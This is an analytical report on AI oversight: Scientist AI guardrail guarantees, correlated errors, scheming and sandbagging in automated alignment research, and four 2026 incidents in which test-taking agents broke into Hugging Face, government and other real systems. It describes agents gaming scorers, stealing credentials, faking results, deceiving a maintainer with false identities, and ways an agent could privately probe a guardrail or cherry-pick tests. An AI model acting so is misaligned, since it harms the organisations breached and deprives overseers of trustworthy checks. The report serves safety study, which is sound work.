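Bengio and colleagues give the example of a number that moves up or down by one at each step, partly in response to the predictor's published forecast. A predictor secretly aiming for +10 would push the number up when it is below +10 and down when it is above. But a predictor that treats up and down symmetrically must match any push at +5 with an opposite push at −5, so it can't steer the number to +10. It could still steer the number to zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The protection depends on how many such symmetries the real world has and whether the predictor's questions can express them, and Bengio and colleagues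 analyse neither. They also say the requirement is hard to test by observing a system's behaviour.

There is also an engineering problem. Training requires asking the predictor what would happen if it gave various answers, and Fornasiere and colleagues say that how to get accurate replies remains an open question.

A laboratory could also break the rule without changing the training code. Suppose it trains five predictors, uses each for a few months, and keeps the one that caused the fewest delays to its launches. It has then selected a predictor for the consequences of its answers. This would favor a predictor that rates risks too low, even if nobody intended that.

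### Ten thousand errors, three errors and one

To give a sense of scale, Bengio and colleagues imagine the predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. H is severe harm to many users who were healthy at the start. The chatbot would have to wear each user down gradually, and the predictor would have to keep passing its harmful replies. With 100 users and 100 critical replies for each, H requires 10,000 false negatives. Suppose that, among predictors with the same loss, 1% make any given one of these errors. If the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all of them is

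0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000.

Bengio and colleagues call the 1% merely illustrative and point out that their theorem doesn't assume independence. The tiny result, however, depends entirely on independence and on the number of errors. Let k be the number of errors that H requires and p the probability of each. Suppose also that a common cause, meaning a single flaw that produces all the errors at once, has probability c. The chance that all the errors occur is then

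c + (1 − c) × p^k.

The table uses 1% for p and 0.1% for c.

| Errors needed | Chance if errors are independent | Chance with a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 0.1001% |
| 10,000 | 10^−20,000 | 0.1% |

Because of the common cause, the probability of the harm is at least 0.1%, however many errors the harm requires. Requiring 10,000 errors instead of three therefore barely lowers that probability, though it would lower it by an enormous factor if there were no common cause.

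Errors in a neural network are likely to share a cause because a network tends to give similar answers to similar questions. If the predictor has wrongly learned that replies in a warm, supportive tone are harmless, that one rule could let all 10,000 replies through. The guardrail can also fail because it compares two estimates from the same predictor. If the predictor gives the same estimate for allowing a certain kind of reply as for blocking it, the rise is always zero and the guardrail never blocks it.

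The paper's more detailed analysis allows for this by counting the effective number of independent errors, so 10,000 errors from one false rule would count as roughly one. Bengio and colleagues also grant that dangerous predictors would be more common if harmful errors barely affected the loss. They reply that a systematic misunderstanding would usually be inconsistent with the predictor's other answers, for instance to a rephrased question, and that training penalises such inconsistency.

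This reply works best for a misunderstanding that affects many ordinary questions. A false rule that matters only for rare, dangerous systems would cause few clashes and add little to the average loss. Bengio and colleagues require training to give safety questions more than negligible weight, which should help. Still, R_shell is at least the share of networks whose blind spot is bad enough to let H happen, and we can't estimate that share from the figure of 10^−20,000.

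### How many errors the deployment decision takes

The laboratory's decision rests on a single forecast, so one false negative is enough to release a dangerous system.

The error also doesn't have to be very large. In the earlier example, the true risk was 3% and a forecast of 0.5% led to release. Even if the posterior gave the correct 3%, the predictor would be off by only 1.8 in log-odds, which is an ordinary mistake for a system that estimates small probabilities.

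The staff could split the question into separate ones about cyberattacks, biological weapons and escape from oversight. This would make the answers easier to check, but if the system is dangerous in only one of these ways, one wrong answer is still enough for a catastrophe.

A staged release helps more. The laboratory might first give the system to a few testers, then to paying customers, and finally remove some of its restrictions, with a new forecast before each stage. A disaster that can happen only after the last stage would need three false negatives. If each had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all three would be one in a million. But the laboratory would be asking the same predictor nearly the same question three times, so the chance is probably much closer to 1%, unless each stage produces evidence that changes the forecast.

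A catastrophe may still require thousands of steps after the release. But if the released system is an agent that can plan and coordinate those steps itself, the predictor only has to contribute one uncoordinated mistake. The theorem is of little help here because it concerns goals that arise inside the predictor.

### Honest mistakes and the 2024 bound

The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes, including those in the posterior. If the posterior put the risk at 0.5% when the true risk was 3%, a predictor that matched the posterior perfectly would not count as dangerous, even though it would lead the laboratory to release the system.

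The earlier paper *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) covers part of this problem, which is how to limit the true probability of harm when several theories fit the data and nobody knows which is right. It compares the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory. The others could outvote that member. Following the most pessimistic member is safe, but it gives a member with an absurd theory too much influence, so the rule must also depend on how plausible each theory is.

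Suppose three theories about the laboratory's new system remain after the data are in.

| Theory | Posterior | Chance of serious harm if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 2% |
| C | 1% | 40% |

The posterior-weighted average is 0.67%, below the laboratory's 1% limit. The 2024 rule ranks the theories by plausibility and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a share s of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest harm estimate among them. With s at 5%, it keeps A and B, and the estimate is 2%. With s at 0.5%, it also keeps C, and the estimate is 40%. Both estimates exceed the limit, so the laboratory would hold the system back in either case.

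The guarantee is that the true chance of harm never exceeds this estimate, at any time, with probability at least 1 − δ. Here δ is the chance of failure that the designers accept. The condition is

s < δ × P(true theory),

where P(true theory) is its prior, before any data. The guarantee holds even if the data don't come from a stable source. Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent observations from a fixed source. With enough data, the theory with the highest product of posterior and harm estimate gives an upper limit on the true chance of harm. They don't show how much data is enough.

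Both results assume that the true theory is on the list and has a prior above zero, but in practice that prior could be tiny. If the prior halves with each extra bit of description, a true theory that takes 100 bits to write down has a prior of about 8 × 10^−31. With δ at 5%, s would have to be below 4 × 10^−32. The rule would then keep theories with almost no support, and at least one of them would probably predict disaster from nearly any action.

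A small experiment showed this trade-off. An agent repeatedly chose among ten options with unknown rewards, and a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the episode. Over 10,000 episodes, a very low s made the guardrail block almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. A high s let the agent earn more but led to frequent explosions. With a high s, the guardrail also usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true chance of causing an explosion was 50%.

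The 2024 and 2026 results cover different errors. The 2024 paper assumes the system can calculate the posterior exactly and lists the effect of approximation errors as an open problem. The 2026 paper is about departures from the posterior and assumes the posterior is good enough. A laboratory would need both results, and even together they wouldn't protect it from a hazard that none of the plausible theories includes.

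### Many acceptable answers can add up

Many answers that each add only a little risk can together add a lot. In the 2024 experiment, one guardrail had access to the true theory and so made no errors, yet explosions were still common when it allowed actions with up to a 10% chance of causing one. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% chance of disaster, has a 93% chance of at least one disaster.

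The 2026 guardrail has the same weakness. Suppose a predictor releases 1,000 answers that each raise the log-odds of H by 0.01. If these increases add up, the total is 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. A one-in-a-million risk then becomes a risk of about 2%, even though the increase from each answer was far below an α of 0.69.

Bengio and colleagues therefore add a condition that the posterior itself, working behind the guardrail, must stay within A_safe over the whole period. They say designers have to check or assume this, because it doesn't follow from the rule for single answers. One remedy they suggest is to divide a risk budget among the answers. To keep the total rise at 0.69 over 1,000 answers, each could add at most about 0.0007. A neural network's errors are probably much larger than that, so the guardrail would have difficulty telling acceptable answers from unacceptable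 ones.

### Two numbers that nobody can calculate

Bengio and colleagues say that neither C_bad nor R_shell can be computed directly in practice. R_shell is especially hard to estimate because random networks almost never predict well, so researchers would have to find low-loss networks by luck before they could count the dangerous ones among them. Methods from statistical physics may help sample these low-loss networks.

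Tests could show that the numbers are too large. Researchers could train many small predictors, group them by loss and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it. Researchers could also check whether anything that influences training, such as the size of the updates, helps identify the dangerous predictors in a group. If it does, training may concentrate on them by accident, and C_bad could be large.

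A weaker result does not depend on C_bad, so it holds even if C_bad is large. With unlimited computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, so it is safe if the posterior is. But this does not show that any real predictor is safe, because real predictors have limited computing power.

Bengio sounded more confident in the 80,000 Hours interview, which took place before the paper came out. He called it "astronomically unlikely" that a predictor would achieve a difficult and harmful goal. He also said the mathematics probably wouldn't apply to an early, rough version, because that version wouldn't meet all the conditions, but he thought it would probably be fine as a guardrail.

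The gap is likely due to different starting points. The theorem assumes a network that starts with random settings, and the paper specifies that the full predictor doesn't start from an existing language model. The stopgap guardrail, a fine-tuned language model, would start from a network that already imitates people, including people who deceive and pursue goals. Coordinated errors may be much more common among such networks, and the argument that a random network is unlikely to have a goal doesn't apply to them.

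### A goal inside the network

Training might produce a network with an inner optimiser, a process that pursues its own goal even though the training objective doesn't reward that goal. Because it has a goal, a single inner optimiser could produce thousands of false negatives and keep them consistent.

Critics outside LawZero have argued that accurate prediction makes this more likely. To forecast what companies, governments and other AI systems will do, a network has to model planning, which is also a very general way to solve problems. The best predictor might therefore be one that plans. In the theorem's terms, they expect C_bad to be large because training would favour a skill that often comes with goals.

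Bengio and colleagues reply that the theorem covers dangerous predictors whatever the source of their errors. An inner optimiser would have to appear in the system's explanations for its forecasts, or else keep up a pattern of errors that training penalises. They also distinguish between modelling a planner and being one, since a good predictor can forecast a thief's next move without having the goal of stealing.

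That distinction answers the claim that prediction requires goals, but it doesn't show that training will keep the two apart. The point about explanations helps only if the network's real reasoning appears in them, and Bengio and colleagues concede that it may not. This is a form of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get an AI to report what it actually believes, and they claim to have solved only part of it. The penalty for errors may also be small, since a harmful process could answer almost every question honestly and would need only one false answer to affect the laboratory's decision.

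### Turning the predictor into an agent

An old objection to AI systems that only answer questions is that somebody will use them to act by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal. The answer itself may also be a problem, because the most accurate reply to a question about how to cure a disease might be a plan that includes building a powerful agent.

Bengio, who plans to build such an agent himself, told 80,000 Hours that the danger comes from training the agent separately from its guardrail. If the agent learns to predict the guardrail's answers, it can look for harmful actions that the guardrail wrongly approves. He called such a fully adversarial contest "hopeless", because no guardrail is perfect. He proposes to train the two together as one network and to keep the agent away from actions where the guardrail's estimates are unreliable.

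Bengio said in the interview that similar mathematics would give this agent the same kind of guarantee. The 2026 paper doesn't include such a proof. Bengio and colleagues exclude from its scope the safety of agents built on the predictor and interactions between several predictors. They also warn that training the predictor on feedback from its own actions would bring back the pressure their design is meant to remove.

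Critics also doubt that a system that never experiments could compete with agents, since it is often impossible to tell causes from correlations without intervening. The paper's reply is that people or ordinary software can run the experiments while the predictor estimates the results and risks. This may preserve the predictor's neutrality, but the complete system then acts on the world, and the theorem covers only one part of that system.

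The calculation about coordinated errors can also fail when an agent can retry, because the agent can find the guardrail's scattered, independent errors and combine them. Suppose again that the harm needs 10,000 false negatives, and that the guardrail passes 1% of harmful actions at random. If the agent gets one attempt at each step, its chance of completing all the steps is 10^−20,000. If it can try up to 1,000 different versions of each action, its chance of getting one through is 99.996% at each step, and its chance of completing all 10,000 steps is about 65%.

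An agent that submitted every version to the guardrail would make about a million attempts, and 99% of them would fail, so a laboratory that kept records would have plenty of warning. But if the agent had learned to predict the guardrail's answers, it could search privately and submit only the actions that would pass.

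## What a wrong goal adds when the AI acts for itself

An autonomous researcher can make the same honest mistakes as a predictor. If it also has a wrong goal, it may find new ways to reach the same wrong answer when people check its work, and it can do harm before anyone makes a decision.

### How a goal coordinates errors

Here, a system has a goal if its choices depend on whether they bring some outcome closer. It doesn't need feelings or awareness. A chess program, for example, has the goal of winning, and it drops a plan of attack as soon as its opponent blocks it.

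A shared false assumption can also push many errors in one direction, but it doesn't make the researcher work around corrections. Suppose an autonomous researcher wrongly assumes that short tests show how a system will behave over several weeks. Its studies will all underrate the danger of long runs, and they will all improve once a reviewer corrects the assumption. If the researcher is instead trying to get the new system approved, rejecting one study only gives it a reason to look for another with the same result.

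Selective testing shows how much difference this can make. Say the new system is dangerous, each test has a 20% chance of missing the danger, and the reviewers ask for three tests. If the researcher runs each test once and reports what it finds, the chance that all three miss the danger is 0.8%. If it tries up to ten versions of each test and reports one that the system passed, the chance of three clean results is

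(1 − 0.8^10)³ ≈ 71%.

This assumes that the versions miss the danger independently. The researcher wouldn't have to falsify anything, because every result it reported would be genuine.

Keeping a record of earlier steps also helps an agent that pursues a goal. Suppose three barriers stand between an agent and something it shouldn't reach, and each attempt at a barrier has a 1% chance of success. The agent would need about a million tries on average if it had to start again from the first barrier after every failure, but only about 300 if it could save its progress. The Scientist AI keeps no memory between questions, but an autonomous researcher can hardly work without notes, saved files and the results of earlier experiments.

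Finally, unlike a predictor's answers, an agent's actions take effect before anyone reviews them, as when the agent sends an email. A laboratory could require approval for every step, but an autonomous researcher working for weeks may take many thousands of steps, and checking them all would remove most of the speed that made the plan attractive.

### Narrow aims and lasting aims

The harm also depends on whether the AI's goal outlasts the task. A goal such as getting a high test score or a reviewer's approval ends with the task, whereas a goal such as gaining power or avoiding changes to the AI's training carries over from one task to the next.

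Carlsmith compares the problem to reviewing the work of three employees: one who makes ordinary mistakes, one who wants good performance reviews, and one who is secretly trying to make the company fail. A manager who can catch the second may still miss the third, who cares about staying hidden even after the review is over. Similarly, if a test rewards an AI for revealing that it would cheat, an AI that only wants the reward will reveal it, but one with a hidden long-term plan may not.

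In the deployment example, a researcher with a narrow aim would write a reassuring safety assessment if reviewers rated such assessments higher. That could lead the laboratory to release a dangerous system, so even a narrow aim can contribute to a catastrophe. But the researcher would not care what the system did afterwards, and if the laboratory started to reward it for finding faults, it would look for faults or invent them.

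An autonomous AI researcher with a lasting goal would have a reason to care which system came next. It might approve a successor that shared its goal and report faults in one that didn't. It might also do excellent work for months, until the laboratory trusted it with a decision that mattered. Changing the reward for one task wouldn't remove its reason to do any of this. This flaw is the most severe, even if it is also the least likely, because it could lead to people losing control of AI altogether.

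The boundary is not sharp, because access, computing power and influence help with almost any aim. An agent with an hour to pass a test has little use for power that lasts for years. But as laboratories give agents longer tasks, more of the behaviour associated with lasting aims becomes useful for narrow ones.

### What scheming would do to alignment research

Carlsmith expects a scheming AI, one with a hidden lasting aim, to interfere with alignment research in several ways. For example, it could plant errors in the work. Scientists have a good record of evaluating research in physics or biology, but he points out that they have rarely had to do so while many of the researchers were trying to deceive them. A laboratory would therefore need stricter checks than it needs to catch honest mistakes.

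Stricter checks don't help if the AI withholds its best work, which researchers call sandbagging. The laboratory might see sound but mediocre research and conclude that the problem was hard. Meanwhile, the AI could do its best work on making systems more capable, so good results in one field would be weak evidence of its effort in another. This would defeat the purpose of the bootstrapping plan.

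A scheming AI might also have what Carlsmith calls rogue options, such as copying itself out of the laboratory's control or manipulating staff. The laboratory would have to block these as well as check the research.

Carlsmith doubts that this has to happen. Scheming requires an AI that plans, understands its own situation and has long-term goals. In 2025, he thought the models of the time were quite unlikely to be scheming, and he expected the first AIs able to do top-level alignment research to resemble them if progress was fast. Alignment research as a whole has a long-term goal, but each AI might only need to complete a limited task. An AI may not need to know much about the company that runs it to study the inside of a neural network.

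Some people think the opposite, that any AI able to do science at the level of the best humans will reflect on what it wants and turn against its developers. Carlsmith does not analyse this view in depth, but he notes that it leads to strong predictions about what science people can do with AIs that don't scheme. Each useful result from an AI with no hidden goal counts slightly against the view, though a good schemer would also produce useful results.

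If the only capable AIs were schemers, a laboratory could still try to get safe research out of them for a while. Carlsmith is more hopeful about this for research that people can check by experiment or proof than for what he calls conceptual research, which people can judge only by thinking and arguing. He considers safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. The laboratory's decision would depend on this overall assessment, which is the part of the research that is hardest to check.

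### Four incidents in 2026

Nobody has caught an autonomous researcher scheming against an alignment project, but several AI agents broke into or tried to manipulate real systems in 2026. Most were taking cybersecurity tests, in which an AI attacks a practice target so its developer can measure its skill.

The largest case was an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the attack in August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

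The attack led Anthropic to search its records, where it found the breaches described in its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found another case during its own tests and disclosed it in its *Incident Report*.

The fourth case involved a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The details below come from press accounts of statements by OpenAI and the Australian government, including TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* and ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

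The table gives the position as these sources described it between July and September 2026.

| Incident | Apparent aim | Scale | Time until the developer or tester noticed | Known damage | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Pass a cybersecurity test, largely by fooling its automated scorer | About 700 agents in the attack, of about 1,200 that communicated | 8 days to an alert, 9 to the link with Hugging Face | Agents ran code on 41 production servers, took credentials and limited internal data, and copied four private code repositories | Hugging Face replaced credentials; OpenAI began rebuilding compromised systems and stopped using the main model |
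| Anthropic's three incidents, from April | Find a hidden piece of information in a practice attack | 6 of 141,006 runs, affecting three organisations | About three months for the earliest | Stolen credentials, access to several hundred rows of data, and harmful code that ran on 15 systems | Anthropic stopped its cyber tests, told the organisations and worked with the two it had reached |
| AISI's tests, 25–28 July | Solve a cybersecurity challenge | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs | Up to three days; AISI contained it about an hour after discovery | No real-world harm found | AISI and GitHub removed what the agent had left and notified users |
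| Medicare portal, 18 June | Find figures on public medicine spending | One reported breach; three other agencies possibly affected | 54 days, and 84 until the government heard | An agent viewed non-public files and wrote files to a server; no personal data known to be involved | OpenAI supplied technical information; a government investigation continued |

Anthropic's and AISI's figures can't be compared as rates, because Anthropic counted only runs in which a model broke into real organisations. AISI counted any action outside the limits of the test, whether or not it succeeded, and deliberately gave its agents open internet access. In AISI's test, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of 43 runs, or about 21%.

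### How a test score became an attack

In the Hugging Face case, the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an AI must attack a program through one particular weakness. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. In OpenAI's own tests, 198 of the 898 tasks were never solved by any model. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. After some of them found a way to leave messages, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, according to Wijk and colleagues. Within hours they had a general method for producing the answers the test asked for. But they had read the research paper behind the test and wrongly concluded that the scorer would examine how they got each answer, so hundreds of agents worked on fooling that check.

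One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. Wijk and colleagues found that nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to it. No person had appointed it, and it had no unusual aim. It had the same impossible task as the agent that had started the message board, and a larger budget.

OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, because many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a passing grade.

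But some of the behaviour doesn't fit a simple desire for a high score. Agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances but give the others useful information. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought the shared research would be useful and were inclined to help their peers. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and believes the habit spread to situations where nobody had authorised it. The habit made the attack larger, though it would be welcome in a research team.

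Still, there is little sign that the agents had a lasting aim. The attack slowed sharply by 12 July, after many of the runs had ended and the agents had found little that would help them with the scorer. Agents that wanted power for its own sake would have had reason to value their new access even if it didn't help with the test. This is only modest evidence, because the investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

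The agents' work did outlast them, because later agents found and used what they had left behind. This can happen even if no agent has a long memory. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left in the company's systems, and used it to regain administrator access there. In AISI's tests, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

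### Persistence, false beliefs and ordinary research

OpenAI had trained the main model in the Hugging Face attack to be persistent, because long tasks require it. OpenAI's technical report says that agents were more likely to use the message board the longer they worked. Training had also rewarded some of the wrong behaviour. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it obtained the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that such cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the model.

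Mythos 5 showed similar persistence in one of Anthropic's incidents. To publish a harmful software package, it needed an account, which required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number. It tried several ways to get money for a phone number, failed, and then found an email provider that didn't require one. The package was public for about an hour. A real company's scanner installed it automatically, and Mythos 5 obtained the company's credentials. It had not chosen the company and didn't know that it existed.

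Anthropic says it found no evidence that any of its models was pursuing a goal of its own. The instructions wrongly said the models had no internet access, so they mostly treated real companies as part of the exercise. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

That explanation fits some of the runs better than others. An internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real. Mythos 5 first reasoned that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. An older model, Opus 4.7, recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real and carried on. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. A false belief can lead an agent with the right goal to do harm, but an agent that is keen to finish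 may also be too quick to accept beliefs that let it continue.

In AISI's most serious case, an agent tried to insert harmful code into a public software project. It created false identities to press a maintainer to accept the code, and edited its earlier posts to look harmless when somebody challenged it. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, but AISI saw the same kind of behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed. AISI says it can't yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

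The Medicare case is the closest to ordinary research, since the agent was only looking for statistics. It was taking an internal OpenAI test, and when the portal blocked some of its requests, it got in anyway. According to ITPro, it viewed aggregate statistics and internal file names. TechRadar reports that details of how it got in were not public. An autonomous researcher looks up information constantly, so this incident suggests that the problem isn't confined to agents told to attack something.

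### How long the developers took to notice

The eight-day delay in the Hugging Face case understates how long the problem had existed. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. A security alert on 27 June led staff to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After a system failed on 4 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator access. The responders made repairs, and the cyber tests resumed on 7 July, one day before agents found another way out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

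Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did, announcing a security incident on 16 July, three days before the alert that started OpenAI's investigation. In Anthropic's case, the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. The Australian government's systems also failed to detect the Medicare breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

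OpenAI found the Medicare breach on 11 August, while reviewing old activity for misaligned behaviour, but didn't tell the government until 10 September. ITPro reports that the company said it needed the time to validate and investigate the facts. The delay that matters to anyone whose systems an agent has entered is the time from the breach until they are told, which was 84 days in this case.

### A trivial aim, but limited damage

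The agents in these incidents broke into real organisations just to get a test score or a table of statistics. This suggests that having a petty aim doesn't limit the harm an agent can do. The limits come from its skill, its access and the defences it meets, and skill and access grow as laboratories build more capable agents and trust them with more.

They also support a more reassuring conclusion, because the known damage was small compared with what the agent's access might have allowed. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He thought it was fairly cautiously finding out what it could do. An agent whose goal is to pass a test has no reason to destroy a company's data unless doing so helps it pass.

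Outsiders also prevented some of the harm. In AISI's case, a maintainer refused the agent's code, and the software registry's security systems automatically removed the package that Mythos 5 had published. AISI warns that in several cases the difference between failure and success was narrow and depended on an alert person. The limited damage in these few incidents is therefore weak evidence about how much damage the next one would do, especially if the next agent is more skilled. OpenAI took the risk seriously enough to pause some of its training afterwards.

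A wrong action is easier to identify afterwards than a wrong forecast because it usually leaves a record. Suppose a predictor estimates a 3% risk of disaster at 0.5%, and the laboratory releases the system. In 97% of such cases there is no disaster, and the forecast looks sound. Even a disaster wouldn't prove the forecast wrong, since events with a 0.5% chance sometimes happen. By contrast, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past runs and identified the six in which a model had broken into a real system.

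But an agent may tamper with the record. Agents had faked results in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied. All the fakes they found were small, obvious trials, though they can't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see, which is hard to reconcile with the altered results in the transcripts it gave the investigators. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents mostly seemed to be trying to fool the automated scorer and rarely to deceive people.

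The transcripts were also too long for people to read in the time available, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them. They caught it making errors and judging the agents it was studying too charitably, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. A laboratory that uses one AI to judge whether another is safe is in much the same position.

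Flawed research would be harder to recognise in an agent's logs than a break-in. If an autonomous researcher left out the test that a dangerous system would have failed, the logs might show only an ordinary choice about how to spend limited time. Almost anyone who saw the conduct in the incidents would recognise it as wrong, so the incidents probably make an agent's mistakes look easier to identify than they would be in a safety assessment.

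None of the four incidents took place during alignment research. Three involved cybersecurity tests in which the developers or testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards and asked the agents to attack something. Agents would probably break into systems less often during other work. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software used in its customers' versions. Agents may also behave differently when they think they are in a test.

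In other respects, alignment research could be more dangerous. The agents in the Hugging Face case had to break into OpenAI's internal systems, whereas an autonomous researcher might have permission to change training code and monitoring software from the start. It could also face impossible tasks. If a laboratory rewards it for showing that a new system is safe, but the system is dangerous, it can earn the reward only by wrongly concluding that the system is safe.

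## Which errors come to light in time

To find an error before release, a laboratory needs something to check the AI's answer against. This is hard to get for a forecast or a safety assessment, because the correct answer depends on what the new system does once people rely on it.

### Scoring a predictor's record

Many forecasts can be checked quickly. A laboratory can ask its predictor thousands of questions about next month's events and score the answers when the month is over. Nobody has to understand how the predictor reached its answers, and a persuasive explanation doesn't improve the score. The scores will show whether the predictor is badly miscalibrated on ordinary questions.

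Rare harms need a much longer record. Suppose the predictor rated 300 past releases as low-risk and none of them led to serious harm. If the true risk of such a release were p, the chance of 300 in a row without harm would be

(1 − p)^300,

which is about 5% when p is 1%. The laboratory can therefore say with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1%. More generally, n cases without a failure support an upper limit of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication with a procedure.

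By the same rule, supporting a claim that the risk is at most one in 10,000 takes 30,000 cases without a failure. In the earlier example, where the possible loss was $100 billion, the laboratory needed a limit that low. No developer has released anything like 30,000 systems. A developer could count conversations or days of use instead, but a million conversations with the current system provide much less evidence about a successor with new abilities than about the current system.

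The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed any failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of medical studies, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they followed for how long, before accepting a report of no harm. If a laboratory's monitoring catches only one failure in ten, 30,000 apparently clean cases support a limit of 0.1% rather than 0.01%. Developers took weeks or months to notice some of the incidents of 2026, so this correction could be large.

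### Checking answers against one another

A laboratory that can't wait for outcomes can still check whether a predictor's answers are consistent with each other. If the predictor gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, at least one answer is wrong.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built a test on this idea. They generated sets of logically related questions, put each question to the forecaster separately, and measured any contradiction by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the answers. For an event with stated probability a and its opposite with stated probability b, the measure is

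V = −2 ln[√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)].

V is zero when the two probabilities add up to 100%. Paleka and colleagues count a V of 0.01 or more as a failure, which is about what answers of 50% and 60% produce. The measure is stricter for rare events, so a predictor that gives serious harm a 0.5% chance and no serious harm a 97% chance also fails, even though its answers add up to 97.5%.

Checks that break a question into parts are probably more useful for a release decision. Suppose the predictor puts the risk of serious harm at 0.5%. Asked separately, it gives a 10% chance that customers will let the system run unattended for weeks, and a 20% chance of serious harm if they do. Together these imply a risk of at least 2%. Staff then know before release that at least one of the three estimates is wrong, but not which one.

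Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters built on eight language models available in 2024. The more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate when scored against the actual outcomes. For some checks, including those on conditional probabilities, the correlation with accuracy was above 0.9, while others were nearly useless for predicting accuracy. They then built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. It became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not on other checks, and its forecasts became no more accurate.

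Consistency therefore seems to be a sign of a good forecaster, but a less reliable one once developers aim for it directly. This is a reason for caution about the Scientist AI, whose designers expect training to penalise inconsistent answers. The comparison is loose, though, because Paleka and colleagues adjusted answers after the forecaster had produced them and did not train a network to be consistent.

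The more serious gap is that a predictor can be consistent and wrong. If it has wrongly learned that long unattended runs are harmless, it may give a 0.5% chance of harm, a 99.5% chance of no harm, and a 1% chance of harm during long runs. These answers are consistent with each other, because an error that lowers every related estimate need not produce a contradiction.

### The question with no resolved cases

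The laboratory most needs to know whether a system more capable than any before it will betray its users once it can succeed. No earlier system has had that opportunity, so the laboratory has no outcomes against which to score a predictor's forecasts.

Good behaviour by weaker systems doesn't show that stronger ones will behave well. A system that would never betray anyone and one that would do so only when it was sure to succeed behave identically until that chance arrives, so no number of earlier trials can distinguish them by their behaviour. Even a year of good service after release doesn't show which kind a system is, and a betrayal would reveal it too late.

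Bowkis and colleagues likewise point out that a laboratory can't safely test a new system by putting it in a position to do serious harm. Researchers have to measure proxies instead, such as scores on honesty tests, results from weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave, and signals from inside the network. They then have to judge how much these proxies reveal about what the system would do if it could cause serious harm.

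A predictor could at least build a record on the proxies. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* proposes training a forecaster on past generations of models, so that it learns to predict the failures of generation N+1 from what people knew at generation N. Such questions resolve within weeks or months of a new model's completion. If a predictor did poorly on them, the laboratory would have good reason to distrust its predictions about betrayal. Success would be encouraging, but there are no resolved cases to show whether that skill carries over to betrayal.

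### How careful research can mislead

The same outcome is missing for the autonomous researcher, but this AI delivers a large body of studies and an argument that combines them. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned that such work could look convincing but contain errors that nobody finds. They set aside cases where a scheming agent sabotages the work or where the researchers know they have found no solution.

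The overall safety assessment has to be calibrated, and it has to show a low risk before the laboratory can proceed. If the new agent will join the research workforce, the assessment must also cover whether people will be able to judge that agent's work well enough to assess the next agent.

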